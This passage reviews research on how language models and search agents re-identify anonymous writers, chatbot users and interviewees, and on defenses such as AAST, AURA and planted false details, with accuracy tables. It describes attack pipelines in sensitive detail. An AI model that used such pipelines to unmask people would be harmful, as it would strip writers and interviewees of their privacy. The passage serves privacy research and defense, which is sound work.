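All these attacks rely mainly on what people say, so changing only the style of the posts would probably do little to stop them. Lermen and colleagues discuss other countermeasures but do not test them. Platforms could limit how fast programs can download posts, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. Companies that run language models could monitor their use and train the models to refuse. The team is pessimistic about monitoring and refusals because each step of the pipeline looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. Users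 could rewrite their posts with a language model, but the team expects some clues to survive. They warn that anyone who keeps a username for a long time should assume that others can link it to their name or other accounts. Limits on downloading would also protect people who never rewrite anything.

An attacker can also compare the texts themselves instead of summaries. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026, a different pair from SALA's developers) describes a knockout contest between candidate texts. A quick similarity search first shrinks the pool. The program then divides the remaining texts into random groups, and a language model picks the text in each group that most likely shares an author with the anonymous one. The winners go on to further rounds, and the final ranking combines votes from several runs. On anonymized reviews, this method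 found texts by the same author among tens of thousands with accuracy well above chance. Hiding among many other writers therefore protects a person less than it would if a model had to compare all the texts at once.

### Recognizing chatbot users from their messages

A person's chatbot history is also a collection of texts. Some services forward messages to a chatbot company without the sender's name or internet address. A writer might use one of these services to hide their identity when asking a hosted model to anonymize a text, but the company can still read the messages.

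In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues tested whether an LLM provider could work out who sent anonymous prompts. Their benchmark, PromptAnonBench, uses two collections of real conversations: SWE-Chat, with about 4,000 between 146 developers and AI coding agents, and WildChat, with about 173,000 between some 25,000 people and OpenAI's models. The researchers treated the newest quarter of the conversations as anonymous and the older ones as the histories of known users. The attack converts each anonymous conversation into an embedding and looks for the known user with the most similar conversations. If no user's conversations are similar enough, it labels the sender unknown.

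The researchers set the threshold so that the attack wrongly accepted 10% of the people who had no known history. At that threshold, it re-identified 50% to 75% of about 30 known developers, depending on the method, and up to 10% of the 500 to 1,500 known WildChat users. Random guessing would re-identify at most 5% of the developers and 1% of the WildChat users. The conversations are short, with a median of 58 user-written words in SWE-Chat and 45 in WildChat.

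The WildChat result is less threatening than it may seem, because if known and unknown users were equally common, the attack would wrongly match about as many unknown users as it correctly identified known ones. The result for developers is much stronger, but it comes from only 30 people, so each person accounts for more than three percentage points.

Pham and colleagues found that rewriting did little to prevent re-identification. They used StyleRemix to make every message formal and active, and also tried a scrubber that replaces the names of people, organizations and projects with placeholders and removes emoji, catchphrases and unusual capitalization. Both had little effect. With DP-MLM at an ε of 100 per word, roughly 40% to 50% of the developers were still identifiable, and a language model rated 53% of the rewritten conversations unusable. The team's own defense, which adds text meant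 to mislead the embedding model, did not meaningfully reduce re-identification either.

One reason is that the benchmark counts the attack as successful if it links just one of a person's conversations, so a defense has to work on nearly all of them. Another is probably that these defenses leave the subject unchanged. A developer who spends months on one program will keep asking about the same functions and errors, however a rewriter phrases the questions. The attack did worse when the known conversations were older, which fits this explanation, since people move on to other projects.

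The company can also group anonymous conversations by sender. On a scale where 1 means perfect grouping, the best methods scored about 0.6 for SWE-Chat and 0.5 for WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. Grouping is a risk because one conversation that contains the sender's name may identify the sender of the others. A service that removes names from most messages but misses one could expose much of a person's history.

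### Choosing rewrites for a whole collection

Most rewriters process each text separately, so they can't check whether their outputs still resemble one another. Ma and colleagues designed AAST to choose the rewrites together.

1. A summarizing model condenses each post, which removes much of the writer's phrasing.
2. A language model writes four new versions from the condensed text.
3. The program discards the two versions whose style is closest to the original post.
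4. It chooses between the other two by checking how the whole bundle would look with each of them in it.

For the last step, it calculates

score = 0.6 × P − 0.4 × C

where P is the similarity between this bundle and another bundle by the same writer, and C is the average similarity to the eight closest bundles by other people. A lower score is better. Suppose that one version gives a P of 0.80 and a C of 0.70, for a score of 0.20. Another gives a P of 0.70 and a C of 0.75, for a score of 0.12. The program prefers the second, which makes the writer's bundles less alike and moves this one closer to other people's. If two versions score almost the same, it picks the one that shares fewer letter sequences with the writer's other bundle.

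The table shows how often LUAR's top eight guesses included the right person among the 250 Reddit users. Eight random guesses would include the right person 3.2% of the time. KiP is an earlier program that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to hide an author's style.

| Defense | 1 post | 4 posts | 8 posts | 16 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
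| KiP | 17.6% | 63.6% | 86.4% | 97.8% |
| JAMDEC | 8.4% | 27.2% | 41.6% | 74.8% |
| AAST without joint selection | 14.5% | 35.9% | 53.3% | 75.1% |
| AAST | 3.6% | 11.8% | 31.8% | 60.7% |

On a single post, AAST reduced LUAR's success almost to chance, so it would have looked nearly perfect in a test of single posts. With 16 posts, LUAR's shortlist still included the right person 61% of the time. Joint selection accounts for 14 points of the improvement with 16 posts, and it did not lower the automatic scores for meaning and grammar. RUPTA, an anonymizer that repeatedly rewrites text to balance privacy against utility, did far worse, with LUAR succeeding at least 98% of the time on 16 posts.

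AAST has an advantage in this test because it uses LUAR to choose its rewrites. But much of the protection also held against a separate classifier that counts letter and word sequences. With 16 posts, that classifier's success rate was 79% on the originals, 40% after JAMDEC and 22% after AAST. Ma and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker trained on AAST's output.

Replacing usernames, links, numbers, emoji and repeated punctuation with standard placeholders before AAST condenses the posts is a simpler step that may matter even more. In a test with 16 posts and a different language model writing the new versions, this lowered LUAR's success rate from 64% to 14%. It also lowered the score for preserved meaning from 73 to 51 out of 100, so the researchers left it out of their main Reddit tests. A writer could get some of the benefit by tidying up punctuation and emoji while keeping any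 numbers that matter.

Even without this step, AAST loses a good deal of the original. Single posts averaged 159 words before rewriting and 107 afterwards, and the rewrites scored 55 out of 100 for preserved meaning, compared with 65 for KiP and 20 for JAMDEC. But AAST is designed to keep the main events. In the paper's examples, the rewrites still mention a mother's Parkinson's disease, a loss of faith and an early return from a religious mission. LUAR may make little use of that combination, but a relative would recognize it at once, and the pipeline that summarizes accounts searches for such details.

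Moving a writer's style closer to other people's can cast suspicion on those people, as imitation can, so Ma and colleagues advise particular care when there are few other users to hide among.

AAST also needs all the posts at once, while most people publish them over months or years. It could probably score each new post against those already online, since it adjusts one post at a time, but nobody has tested this. AAST cannot repair a long history of unprotected posts, so someone with such a history may do better to start a new account, provided they don't discuss the same things there.

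### Removing clues that a search agent can use

A long interview raises the same problem as a series of posts, because the clues are spread over many answers. An agent with web search can combine a few clues into a query and check the results against the rest. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, which is designed to protect people from such agents.

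AURA extends the attack-and-edit loop of adversarial anonymization. First, a model with web search reads the interview and lists details that could identify the person, in addition to the usual eight traits. The loop then edits the text using this longer list. AURA uses the edited version only to find which passages changed, and blanks out those passages in the original. A model then proposes several sets of replacements for the blanks. When possible, AURA rules out sets that are still too specific. It then picks the set that leaks least, using the amount of content lost only to break ties.

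The researchers tested this on 53 real interviews in which professionals told Anthropic's AI interviewer how they use AI. They chose these from 1,250 interviews because an agent had already found a plausible identity for each interviewee. To measure utility, they paired facts about the interviewees' backgrounds with points from the interviews, and had a language model check how much of this remained after rewriting. The table shows how many interviewees each of three attackers could still identify.

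| Defense | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a masking tool | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, usual eight traits only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, full list, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
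| AURA, full list, Qwen3.5 35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

With only the usual eight traits, AURA protected people about as well as adversarial anonymization but kept more information. Adding the personal details to the list reduced the number of people identified. This suggests that writers should ask a chatbot which details of their own lives make them easy to find, because a standard list of traits may leave out an unusual project or career change.

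A longer prompt is not necessarily safer. With single rewrites, attackers identified about twice as many people when the prompt was detailed as when it was minimal. The detailed prompt specified what to preserve as well as what to change, and the model probably preserved many of the clues along with the content.

AURA's advantage is a difference of only five people, 7 of 53 versus 12 of 53. The interviewees also never confirmed their identities, so Li and colleagues relied on experts' judgments of who they were. The attackers were static and weaker than the best models of late 2026, and AURA offers no formal guarantee. The Qwen version can rewrite text on local hardware, but in this test DeepSeek V4 Flash first searched the web to compile the list of revealing details. Someone who wants to keep the original private would need another way to compile that list, because even the search queries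 may disclose what the writer is trying to hide.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) solve the problem of unconfirmed identities by generating 822 interviews from public information about real people who had held question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. They tested several defenses, though not AURA, on 143 interviews whose subjects had already been identified by at least one of their attackers. The next table gives the average accuracy of 12 attackers, 11 of which could search the web, and the accuracy of Kimi K3, one of the strongest.

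| Change to the interview | Average | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names and similar identifiers | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Delete passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

These rates are high partly because the people in the test have a lot about themselves online, so the comparison between defenses is more useful. Deleting a few well-chosen passages, only 2.6% of the text, protected people better than masking and paraphrasing the interviews. To find the passages, Wen and Li trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, small enough to run at home, on records of the clues that attackers had used in other interviews.

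Cutting off web search would not be enough either, because Kimi K3 and two other open-weight models still identified between 15% and 28% of all 822 people without it. Telling the models not to identify anyone lowered their average accuracy on the 143 interviews to 21.6%, but the effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.5% to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly, from 42.7% to 47.6%. Gemini's searches still turned up the right person's name for 62% of the interviews, so anyone who could see those searches might identify the person without the model's answer.

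False details worked about as well as deletion and stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. But some passages still pointed to the true details, and several attackers dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. Someone who plants false details across years of posts would have to keep them consistent with one another and with everything else they have written, because an attacker who finds a contradiction can ignore the false detail and rely on the rest.
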